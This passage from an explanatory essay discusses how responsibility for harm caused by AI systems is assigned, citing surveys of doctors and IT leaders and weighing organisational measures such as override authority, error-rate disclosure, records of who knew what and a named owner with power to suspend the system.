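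The Wharton figures may overstate the disagreement if respondents had to pick one party, because two managers who both think responsibility is shared could pick different ones. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* offered junior doctors combined answers about a case in which AI contributed to harm. Of these doctors, 62% chose some form of shared responsibility, 38% held the clinician solely responsible, and nobody chose the developer alone. The list of options also matters. When a survey by ISACA, a professional association, included the board and executives as options, they were the most common answer, at 28%.

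People who expect to be blamed for an AI agent's failures do not always control the agent. *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the United States. Three in four believed that IT leaders would have to answer if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten agreed that their IT department had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits from this worry. Still, an IT director who has to answer for an agent she didn't know existed meets neither the knowledge condition nor the control condition.

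### Choices for an organisation

An organisation can bring responsibility closer to knowledge and control in several ways. The table separates what experiments support from what rests on reasoning.

| Choice | What experiments support | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an independent review | Mock jurors and the public judge the radiologist or hospital less harshly | The review catches more errors |
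| Authority to override or stop the system | Overseers with only one available action feel less responsible | Real authority prevents harm and makes blame fairer |
| Disclosed error rates | Some rates make mock jurors more lenient towards a radiologist | Rates for each type of case help overseers find errors |
| A record of who knew what | No direct test | It separates ignorance from neglect, and warnings from silence |
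| A named owner | No direct test | Someone has both the duty and the power to fix a known fault |

The record should cover the organisation as well as the overseer. If it shows only that Ruth received the warning about fingernails, it will help the clinic blame her. It should also include how long she had for each patient, what the system displayed, whether she could override it, and what the director replied when she told him a minute was too short. Staff may hesitate to report faults if every report becomes evidence against them, so the clinic would need to count a prompt warning in the reporter's favour.

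The advice to name an owner comes mainly from practitioners. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says an AI workflow without anybody's name on it shouldn't be running. The article adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend it. An owner without that authority is just another person to blame. At the skin clinic, the owner should be the director rather than Ruth, because he can lengthen the appointments, demand a fix from the provider, or stop using the system on fingernails until it is fixed.
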